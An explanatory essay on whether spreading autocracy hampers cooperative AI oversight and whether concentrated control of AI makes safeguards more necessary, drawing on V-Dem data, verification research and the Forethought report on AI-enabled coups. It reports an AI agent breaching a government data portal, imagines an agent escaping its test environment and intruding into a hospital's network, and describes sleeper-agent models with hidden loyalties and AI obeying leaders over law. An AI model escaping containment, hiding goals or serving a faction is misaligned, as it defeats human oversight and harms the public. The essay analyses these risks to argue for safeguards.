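# Authoritarian Trends, Concentrated Power and the Oversight of AI

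## What oversight, autocracy and concentrated power mean in this debate

Governments have begun to write laws and negotiate agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and arguments about its risks increasingly concern who holds political power. One argument, raised by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in its 2026 Doomsday Clock statement, is that the spread of autocratic government makes it harder for states to agree on common rules for AI and to check that others keep them. Another is that AI is giving a few states or firms so much power that limits on its use matter more than before. Both can be true, although people often set them against each other, because the first concerns how feasible oversight is and the second how badly the world needs it. Some critics of these arguments warn that safety rules can themselves concentrate power, while others want democracies to take the lead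 in AI before they negotiate with anyone.

### Frontier AI and the forms of oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the few developers that build them. A system leaves this category once newer ones overtake it. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the models' trained parameters. Anyone with the necessary hardware can then run these models, and the developer cannot withdraw them.

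A safeguard is a rule, technical limit or institution that restricts what those who control an AI system can do with it. Many of the safeguards that come from outside the developer are forms of oversight, such as disclosure, outside testing and licensing. Disclosure rules require developers to publish facts about their products. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. Outside testing is more demanding because the company no longer assesses its own work. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, both government bodies, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Licensing requires a developer to get a permit before it builds or sells a system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models to a US Senate subcommittee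 in May 2023.

Inspection sends outsiders to the site. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit enrichment plants and compare the material there with what the government has declared. Finally, a treaty creates binding obligations between states. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets such obligations on human rights and the rule of law but excludes national defence.

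Cooperative oversight is the more demanding arrangement at the centre of the debate. Several states, or states and firms, accept common rules on AI and let others check that they follow them. This checking is called verification. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem specialists call the transparency-security trade-off.

### Autocracy, market concentration and power concentration

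An autocracy is a regime without free and fair multiparty elections. Market concentration means that a few firms supply most of some product. Power concentration, the broadest of these ideas, means that a small group holds a growing share of the ability to decide outcomes, even against resistance. The last phrase comes from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, which Stead and Hobbs adapt to AI in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They reserve "extreme" for cases where AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and entrench the result so that nobody can reverse it.

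Oversight, autocracy and concentrated power can each occur without the others, though writers on AI often conflate them. Stead and Hobbs note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and they count control of hardware among the routes to concentrated power. Yet *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem project's yearly survey, classifies Taiwan as a liberal democracy (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). TSMC's position gives it leverage, but the company does not decide who governs Taiwan or how its courts rule.

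The United States in 2025 is an example of power concentration without autocracy. Nord and colleagues still class the country as a democracy, but they describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. This concentration did not require a monopoly in any market. Their measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in over a century.

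Modern autocracies range from regimes that share power among elites to dictatorships in which one leader rules unconstrained, as the political scientists Little and Meng explain in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024). China in the 2000s was towards the power-sharing end. It held no multiparty elections for its leaders, but a standing committee of nine men took the main decisions, the president faced a two-term limit, and thousands of private manufacturers competed outside the state monopolies. Power still rested with a small group, but China was not then a personalist regime, which is an autocracy in which no party, army or other elite effectively constrains the leader.

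The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Breaking up a dominant chip maker would not restrain a president, and a fair election does not by itself limit what a firm can do with a powerful model. AI may also weaken a check that has operated even in dictatorships, which is that rulers have always needed generals, spies and officials to carry out their orders. Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI systems could replace these people. This possibility gives rise to the term "AI-enabled coup", which means an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters.

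### How V-Dem measures democracy

Most of the figures on autocracy in this debate come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks experts, mostly academics, to rate a country they know on narrow questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media or how much violence accompanied an election. Typically five or more experts answer each question, according to V-Dem's steering committee. A statistical model then combines the answers, giving less weight to experts who often diverge from their colleagues and correcting for those who grade more harshly or leniently.

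Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, set out how these scores become an index. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (E). The formula takes half of their product and half of a weighted average:

Electoral index = ½ (O × S × C × A × E) + ½ (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)

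One weak component sharply lowers the product, whereas in the average a strong component can make up for a weak one. Suppose every adult in a country may vote and voters fill every office, so O and S equal 1, but the other three components equal 0.5. The average is 0.625, the product is only 0.125, and the index is 0.375. Coppedge and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rough threshold for a minimal electoral democracy, so this country would miss it despite universal suffrage.

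The Liberal Democracy Index adds a component L, which covers civil liberties, the rule of law and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. With P for the electoral index, the formula is:

Liberal index = ¼ P^1.585 + ¼ L + ½ (P^1.585 × L)

The unusual exponent is there to turn 0.5 into one third, so that a country at the electoral threshold with a perfect L scores 0.5 overall.

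Alongside the indices stands a scheme called Regimes of the World, which sorts countries into four classes. A liberal democracy combines free and fair multiparty elections with effective checks on the executive, while an electoral democracy has the elections but weaker checks. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair. In a closed autocracy, the chief executive or the legislature faces no multiparty election at all. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not this classification, a caveat that tends to get lost when people quote the headline numbers. For the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues give these figures:

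| Regime class | Countries | Share of world population | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% | United States |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% | India |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% | China |

That makes 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could put them on either side, so Nord and colleagues accept that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

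The population share has a different weakness, its dependence on how India is classified. India has roughly 1.45 billion people, close to 18% of humanity. Counting it as a democracy would lower the share of people in autocracies from 74% to about 56%, but would change the count of countries by only one. India's reclassification also accounts for about 18 of the 24 percentage points added since 2005, when the share was 50% and V-Dem still counted India as a democracy. V-Dem's experts have little doubt about India's current classification. Indonesia and Mexico fall in the uncertain zone just below the line between democracy and autocracy, but India is outside that zone. Other raters draw the line elsewhere. The Economist Intelligence Unit, whose index also covers political participation and political culture, according to the Pew Research Center, placed India among its "flawed democracies"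 for 2024.

Nord and colleagues defend the weighting by population. They argue that because democracy is rule by the people, it matters how many people enjoy it, and that progress in Timor-Leste does not make up for decline in India. That seems a fair reason to report the figure, but it is a poor reason to treat it as a measure of how many governments have changed.

Autocratization is a sustained decline in a country's democratic quality, whether the country starts as a democracy or an autocracy. V-Dem's researchers count a country as autocratizing once yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. In 2025, 44 countries were autocratizing, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 were democratizing. The record was 50, in 2021. Nord and colleagues hesitate to treat the lower count since then as good news, because some countries, including Russia, left the list only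 once their autocratic regimes had stabilized.

The United States had the largest fall of 2025. Its score on the liberal index dropped from 0.75 to 0.57, about three times the next largest drop, and V-Dem's steering committee puts the uncertainty around the new score at 0.51 to 0.62. The country fell from 20th to 51st place and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. According to the V-Dem Institute, experts score election-specific indicators only in national election years, so the 2025 figures for those indicators still reflect the 2024 vote and will next be updated with the 2026 midterms. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, also published a negative report but kept the United States in its "free" category, according to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible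 Score*.

### Whether the decline is real

All of this rests on expert judgement, which can drift. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for the global decline in facts that require little judgement. They reasoned that if leaders were successfully rigging the system, incumbents should be losing less often. But the rate at which ruling parties lose elections has stayed roughly flat since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018; they tried to evade it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists after about 2000 but the number murdered fell from about 2008.

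Little and Meng suspect that the experts' standards have changed more than democracy itself has. V-Dem's model corrects for experts who score harshly, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. If years of alarming news made all the experts stricter at once, scores would fall even where democracy had not declined. Little and Meng concede that leaders may instead have turned to subtler methods that their own data miss, but they think the burden of proof lies with those who claim this.

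Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that the supposedly objective indicators were too easy to satisfy. A government can do a good deal of damage before it loses points on whether several parties are allowed on the ballot, and modern autocrats take care to avoid offences that are easy to document. The researchers also tested whether experts had become more pessimistic in general, which should have lowered scores for most countries and on most indicators. Between 2012 and 2022, however, only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. Fewer than 1.4% of experts revised their earlier scores on any given question, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. The researchers acknowledged, however, that if all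 the experts on a country became stricter in unison, V-Dem's model would probably be unable to correct for it.

In their rejoinder, Little and Meng observed that no critic had disputed that electoral competition was holding steady, and that none of the tests addressed the kind of shared drift they had proposed. They also asked why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened rights and the press, a question their opponents have yet to answer well.

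The newest evidence modestly favours V-Dem. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that global democracy had declined over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the global trend first, to see whether the reminder would make them more pessimistic about the country they know best. On a scale from 0 to 1, it lowered ratings of that country's democratic trend by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Oddly, it lowered ratings of the trend in local restaurant quality by 0.08, which is statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues, who are affiliated with V-Dem, conclude that experts can keep their views of world politics separate from their judgments about their own specialism. But the margin of error on the democracy question is wide enough to include an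 effect as large as the one on restaurants, and changing the order of survey questions is a weak test of how a decade of headlines might affect experts.

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. V-Dem's own steering committee writes that most countries are about as democratic in 2025 as they were in 2015. The average country's score on the liberal index has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak. The fall is larger when V-Dem weights countries by population (30% since 2003) or by economic output (more than 36% since 2000). Little and Meng warn that population-weighted trends depend heavily on how experts code the largest countries.

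If the sceptics are right and much of the measured decline reflects stricter grading, the claim that spreading autocracy is making agreement on AI harder would lose its best-known evidence. The claim that agreement is already hard would still stand, because it depends on a handful of states with advanced AI industries. Nobody in this dispute denies that one of them, China, is a closed autocracy. The sceptics' data do not help in assessing the United States, because they stop in 2020 or 2021 and the American scores that fell most in 2025 concern oversight of the president and freedom of expression, which election results capture badly. The case for safeguards against concentrated power depends least on the global averages, because a company or a president can gain a great deal of power without the country's regime class changing.

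## The view that autocratic rule makes shared oversight of AI harder

Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Since 1947 it has published the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock whose midnight stands for global catastrophe. A board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies sets the hands each year. On 27 January 2026 the board moved them from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the board's reasons. Most of the statement concerns weapons, the climate, biology and AI, but one paragraph is about the kind of government that has to deal with these threats.

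The board describes a rise of "nationalistic autocracy" around the world, including in several countries with nuclear weapons. It concedes that this rise is "not in itself an existential threat", but argues that it impedes international cooperation, makes leaders less accountable for the risks they take, and speeds up other threats by making them harder to reverse. The board says that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China "greatly vary in their autocratic leanings", but that all three prefer grandiosity and competition to diplomacy. Its example of a government that puts AI safety second is the Trump administration, which revoked an earlier executive order on the subject. In a companion page, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board adds that other major powers have the same priorities.

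None of the remedies in the statement requires a country to become a democracy. The board wants the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on military AI, especially its use in nuclear command, and wants governments to cooperate against the use of AI to create biological threats. It evidently thinks that autocratic leaders make cooperation harder but not impossible. It also calls on citizens to insist that their leaders act, and so assumes that citizens have some way to put pressure on them.

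### The argument in four premises

The board does not argue the point at length. Researchers who study how states could check on one another's AI projects supply many of the missing steps, and with their help the argument comes to this:

1. The worst risks of AI cross borders, so one state's restraint is not enough.
2. Shared oversight needs honest disclosure, access for inspectors, and promises that outlast the leader who makes them.
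3. Autocratic rule weakens all three.
4. Nationalist leaders treat international politics as zero-sum, which means that they count another state's gain as their own loss.

The risks that cross borders include AI that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state which held back alone could fall behind its rivals while doing little to reduce these risks. The political scientist Nathan Sears called the general condition "survival interdependence", meaning that a state's survival increasingly depends on other states, even if its leaders do not see this. A member of his doctoral committee describes the idea in the essay *We're all going to die?*. Australia said in 2026 that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached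 a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This was a small-scale case of a cross-border risk that rules for Australian developers would not have prevented.

If restraint has to be mutual, each side needs a way to check the other. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two tasks adapted from nuclear inspection: testing whether a state's declarations about its large AI projects are true, and looking for projects it has not declared. Three of their six proposed methods rely on hardware, using security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

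Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until engineers solve a long list of open problems, whereas the methods that rely on people could start at short notice. This difference matters for the argument about autocracy because any agreement in the near future would rely on people who know what goes on inside a laboratory. There are many such people. Google lists 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models, and OpenAI lists 287 for GPT-4. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would protect whistleblowers because intelligence agencies might miss a secret project, and because people who work on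 one may be afraid of the result.

### How autocratic rule could weaken oversight

Disclosure can fail in an autocracy because the ruler lies, but also because nobody has told him the truth, in which case the government could file a false report in good faith. Dictators usually pick subordinates for loyalty over talent, since a capable general is also the one best placed to start a coup. The resulting state makes poor decisions and cannot handle crises. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes this problem, which specialists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. According to *We're all going to die?*, rulers who fear their armies also deliberately disrupt the flow of information between units.

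Access can fail even when a state admits inspectors. Baker and colleagues warn that the state might punish whistleblowers, or block and alter their messages. Encrypted internet services are of little use to an engineer if the state films her at her desk or has tampered with her computer. The researchers propose that the state send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the verifiers control, all of the same length so that nobody attracts suspicion. They admit that a small, loyal and closely watched team might still keep its secret.

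Their analysis covers any state determined to cheat, not just autocracies, so premise 3 is an inference from it, though a reasonable one. An autocrat has more ways to frighten an engineer, who has no independent court to protect her and no free newspaper to print what she knows. Secrets can still leak from autocracies, however. The essay on dictators and their henchmen lists leaking among the habits of disloyal subordinates, along with shirking, stealing and lying.

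This part of the premise fits personalist regimes best, because promises are least reliable where one person can withdraw them. In an autocracy where a committee shares power, the other members may have reasons to hold the leader to an agreement, and a successor from the same committee may keep it.

### Which premises are about autocracy

Only premise 3 concerns autocracy as such. If the United States, Russia and China were all secure democracies racing to build the best AI, the risks would still cross borders, an agreement would still need inspectors, and nationalist voters could still elect leaders who saw the race as zero-sum. Even friendly autocracies, however, might be unable to trust one another's paperwork.

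The board's phrase "nationalistic autocracy" combines autocracy with national rivalry, and its chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, emphasized rivalry when he presented the Clock. He said that if the world splits into hostile camps with a zero-sum approach, everyone becomes more likely to lose, according to PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026). Much of the current evidence of obstruction also concerns rivalry. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 to slow the pace of AI development, President Trump rejected the idea because it might forfeit the American lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both the United States and China backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind, a fear that doesn't depend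 on autocratic rule.

Autocracies also cooperate a good deal with one another. Observatorio Global's *Authoritarian Cooperation Is Reshaping the Global Order* summarises a 2026 article in which Cheeseman, Bianchi and Cyr argue that authoritarian states now coordinate their diplomacy more than in previous decades. The board's claim that the autocratic trend impedes international cooperation is therefore too broad. The defensible, narrower claim is that autocratic rule impedes agreements that require a government to open itself to outside checks, as cooperative oversight of AI would.

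### An example: reporting AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Fear inside one government could undo an agreement of this sort. In an imaginary case, states A and B promise to notify each other of serious incidents, and both leaders mean it. But officials in B who bring bad news tend to lose their jobs. One night an experimental agent at a company in B escapes its test environment and spends several hours in the computers of a hospital in A before engineers stop it.

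The company has to tell its own government before B can tell anyone else. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents. B has such a law, but the manager in charge remembers what happened to the last person who reported an incident under it, so he records a "test anomaly". The agent had probed the limits of its test environment twice before, and nobody recorded those episodes, for the same reason. Near misses like these are the easiest incidents to hide, because nobody outside the company has seen any damage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes the coverage of near misses among its criteria for incident reporting.

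Suppose a braver engineer does alert the ministry. An official must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the real channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The hospital in A stayed open, so the official has a plausible excuse not to pass the incident on, and strong reasons to use it.

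Reports that clear the threshold must still reach someone with the authority to contact A. As an invented example, suppose four people in turn must each decide independently whether to pass on bad news. If each does so nine times in ten, about 66% of reports reach the top (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If fear lowers that rate to six times in ten, only about 13% do.

Those odds also determine what A can learn when it hears nothing. Assume A believes that the chance of a serious incident in B in any three months is 20%. If 66% of reports would get through, then after three months without one A can lower its estimate to about 8%:

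(0.20 × 0.34) / (0.20 × 0.34 + 0.80) ≈ 0.08

If only 13% would get through, the same calculation gives about 18%, so A has learned almost nothing from B's silence, which an agreement like this is supposed to make reassuring.

Meanwhile the hospital has found traces of an intruder. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Prompt notice lets a government tell which it is facing, but A has received none and may well suspect an attack. A asks to see the company's logs and question the engineers. The engineers assume their answers will reach their superiors, so they repeat the official account, and A cannot tell whether they are lying.

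Eventually A stops sending its own reports, because each one reveals a weakness and A gets nothing in return. Neither side has formally left the agreement. B's leader, who has not heard of any incidents, may think the agreement is working well.

Chernobyl is the obvious precedent. In 1986, Swedish instruments detected fallout from the reactor before the Soviet government announced the accident. That same year, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites.

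### Objections and replies

The first step of the example, a legal duty to report, is missing in many democracies, so even officials who are not afraid to pass on a company's report may never receive one. In their October 2026 commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, although some states have passed such laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers four areas of AI governance, and rules are most often absent for serious-incident reporting. Australia has 45 relevant provisions across the four areas and the United Kingdom has 44, but each has only two on incident reporting.

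Democracies also keep military secrets and leave treaties. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems. Any government might object to that. The executive order in the Bulletin's statement also complicates this view, because one president issued it and another revoked it without needing a vote in Congress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make credible promises about its use of powerful AI, and finds both technical and political obstacles. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's behaviour specification, but current training methods sometimes fail to produce the specified behaviour.

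Defenders of the view can reply that when a democracy changes course, the rest of the world usually finds out. Everyone knew that the order was no longer in force, and other governments could adjust. This is a fair answer to the worry about secrecy, but a weaker one to the worry about broken promises, because knowing that a partner has withdrawn does not restore the commitment. The advantage also shrinks as a democracy silences its own critics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complains that the American government has barred some of its scientists from publishing in the global literature and restricted public data on health and the climate, and that many media platforms are reluctant to challenge those in office for fear of retaliation. Premise 3 works better as a claim about such practices than as a claim about whether V-Dem classifies a country as a democracy or an autocracy.

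Another objection is that an autocrat can commit his country quickly because no legislature can block him. Lee and Hedlin provide some support for this. Bills on incident reporting have stalled in the US Congress, whereas the Chinese government faces no political obstacles, and its internet regulator has already demanded safety testing and protection against loss of control. The usual reply is that an autocrat can also withdraw from an agreement without anyone's approval.

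His orders also have to pass through a bureaucracy. In China, several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI, and some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs, according to the same Delo commentary, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a similar gap. The national AI safety body that China launched in February 2025 mainly represented the country abroad, and in June it did not appear equipped to test advanced models at home. Still, these are problems of organisation and expertise, which democracies have too, and neither source attributes them to officials' fear of their superiors. The objection looks right on the narrow question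 of who can enact rules faster.

Some researchers hope that technology will make the character of a government less important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from the position that verification allows meaningful coordination between countries that deeply distrust each other. A device such as a sensor on a power cable would not rely on people who could lose their jobs for reporting bad news. If the hardware methods of Baker and colleagues worked as intended, they would weaken much of premise 3. This would matter more as AI took over engineering work and left fewer people able to blow the whistle. But the methods are unfinished, and a government would have to allow the devices in and not tamper with them. Sensors in known data centres would also miss a hidden one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore recommends early agreements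 against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, because states may otherwise never be confident that their rivals have no concealed projects. Such a ban would itself depend on governments' willingness to be open.

Finally, the Bulletin's board asserts that autocracy makes cooperation harder but does not measure the effect. Critics say the same of the Clock as a whole. The newsletter essay *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* criticizes the board for combining authoritarianism, nuclear weapons, AI and much else into a single countdown. It also argues that the hands have followed the anxieties of elites at least as much as objective danger. They moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite nuclear near misses. The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, does not claim that the Clock is precise. She calls it a metaphor and a call to action in UChicago News' *Doomsday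 Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), and she said in Medill's *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* that it does not predict the future.

The argument about disclosure, access and promises does not depend on the Clock, so its defenders can accept all this. The lack of evidence is a harder problem for them. Taken at face value, V-Dem's figures show that autocracy has spread, but not that its spread has prevented or ended any agreements. Rivalry between the United States and China has also intensified, and it could explain the same failures. Separating the two causes would require comparing how often autocracies and democracies accept inspection, and how often they keep their promises, when they face rivals of similar strength.

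## The view that concentrated control of AI makes safeguards more necessary

Rulers have never been able to govern alone. A king who wanted a rival arrested needed men to break down the door, clerks to draw up the warrant and peasants whose taxes paid for both. Any of them could refuse, stall or change sides. They seldom did, but a king who lost enough of them lost his throne, and this limited what he could order even in countries without a constitution. *These Parchment Barriers*, by OpenAI's Dean Ball, quotes the philosopher David Hume's point that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion.

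AI could remove this limit. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, and taxes on data centres replace taxes on wages, the people who used to do the work and pay the taxes can no longer withhold either. Constitutions and courts would remain, but they too depend on cooperation, since a judge who rules against a president needs officials and officers to obey the ruling. Supporters of this view conclude that societies must replace the limits that human reluctance used to provide with limits built into their laws and into the machines.

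Using AI in place of soldiers matters because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If a thousand soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, each decides whether to obey, and some will refuse. If the order goes to a thousand copies of a single model, whoever trained the model has largely settled in advance whether any of them will refuse. Developers could in principle train every copy to refuse illegal orders, which would be a more dependable check than human conscience has been, but they could also train every copy to obey.

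Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Journal of Democracy, 2023) was an early attempt to connect AI safety with the defence of democracy. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was mainly concerned with "rogue AIs" that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anybody intended them to. He considered these a threat to democracy and geopolitical stability, and proposed that an international network of laboratories research safe and defensive AI. More recent writers worry at least as much about AI that does exactly what its owner wants. The heads of AI companies have raised this concern too. In September 2026, Sam Altman named "too much concentration of power" as one of two main dangers, along with loss of control to AI, in posts quoted by The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*.

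### AI that answers to a few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, public administration and cyber offence, and that can also run robots. In April 2025 they wrote that this would require capabilities far beyond those of existing systems. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if it existed and each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain. They also estimate that a copy might do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in a day.

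Mature democracies almost never suffer coups. The Forethought researchers see three ways in which advanced AI could change that.

Institutions might deploy AI that is loyal to whoever leads them. The researchers do not expect this to happen by default, because soldiers, officials and the press will scrutinise any system that a government or army adopts. But they worry that ordinary pressures will produce it anyway, even if no one is planning a coup. In one example, engineers at an AI company want a new system to respect ethical limits as well as the law. Managers object that this would harm productivity and overrule them, so the system will carry out unethical instructions as long as they are legal. In another, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority if they conflict. This case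 is especially difficult for a democracy, because an elected president is entitled to command the armed forces. Human officers now have to judge where lawful command ends, but robots will do so only if they are trained to. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

The second risk is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the law while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. The Forethought researchers think company leaders are the most likely source of hidden loyalties, because they oversee the training. They also warn that a loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Democratic institutions are poorly placed to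 deal with this, because a legislature that would object to software openly favouring the governing party has no grounds to object when the bias is hidden and the software has passed every test. The company may also understand the technology far better than the testers do.

The third is exclusive access. A handful of organisations, each run by a few people, develop frontier AI, and their leaders could keep the best systems for themselves on grounds of security or productivity. Opposition parties, courts, newspapers and rival firms can check a government partly because their lawyers and strategists are about as good as the government's. If only one side had advice from superhuman AI, it could find weaknesses in the constitution that nobody on the other side had noticed. This would help a leader who wanted to dismantle democracy slowly as much as one who wanted to overthrow it.

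The risks are greatest if one AI project is far ahead of the rest, but the Forethought researchers think they would be serious even with several projects of similar strength. They also think the aftermath could be worse than that of past coups. Dictators have always had to keep their inner circle content, but a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even his closest allies. He could also use AI to keep his regime in place indefinitely. A ruler whose country led the world in AI might also come to dominate other countries, so people abroad have a stake in the leading country's domestic safeguards.

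### The safeguards they propose

The table sorts most of the proposals in the Forethought report by the risk that each mainly addresses.

| Risk | What developers could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to a leader | Train models to follow the law; forbid help with coups in the models' written rules and in government contracts | Bar partisan use of government AI; let no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
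| Hidden loyalties | Audit models, their training data and the code that trains them; secure all three against tampering | Hire technical experts for both the executive and the legislature; buy military AI from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Share capabilities with several independent groups; disclose what models can do and how the company uses its computing power | Increase oversight of frontier projects; avoid merging them into one unless other risks require it |

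Most of these measures would restore the need for other people's consent. If an army buys from several independent suppliers, someone who corrupts one supplier's systems still doesn't control the others. If a legislature has its own experts, it doesn't have to rely on a president's assurances about a new system. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, reports that Hadshar would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, which would stop any one branch from outclassing the rest.

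Developers of frontier AI write documents, often called model specs, that describe how a model should behave. A clause against helping with coups is easy to write but useless if the model doesn't follow it, so the Forethought researchers want several independent groups to try to make each model break its rules. They also want security that holds against a company's own senior executives, which is unusual because security staff normally report to those executives.

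All the safeguards would have to be in place before AI could meaningfully help a coup, because afterwards the people with the most to lose from them would be in the best position to block them. Some of these safeguards have drawbacks and could themselves concentrate power, as critics of safety rules point out.

### How power could concentrate without a coup

Hadshar has since put more weight on slower routes. *Extreme power concentration*, her profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts with how widely power is still shared. No country earns more than a quarter of global income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Large enterprises also depend on many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and leaders of such undertakings have had to persuade their workers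 that the aim is at least tolerable.

Automation could undo this in stages. Income would move from workers to the owners of capital. Small groups could attempt things that used to require a large workforce, especially if they had access to unreleased models. The first company to automate AI research might gain a lasting lead if it then improved its systems too quickly for anyone to catch up. Hadshar describes three ways such advantages could turn into political power. AI could help people seize institutions, make some of them rich enough to influence or bypass institutions, and leave the public less able to understand what is going on. She expects these to reinforce one another, since wealth buys influence over information and confused citizens are easier to outmanoeuvre.

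Hadshar's invented scenario shows how undramatic a concentration of power might look. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but the council's economic models predict collapse if he does, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but have no need to. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines candidates winning elections with generous handouts while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

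On V-Dem's measures, a country like this might still count as a democracy for some time, because it would hold multiparty elections that the opposition could win. Its decline would be hard to see in the data that both sides use in the dispute over democratic backsliding.

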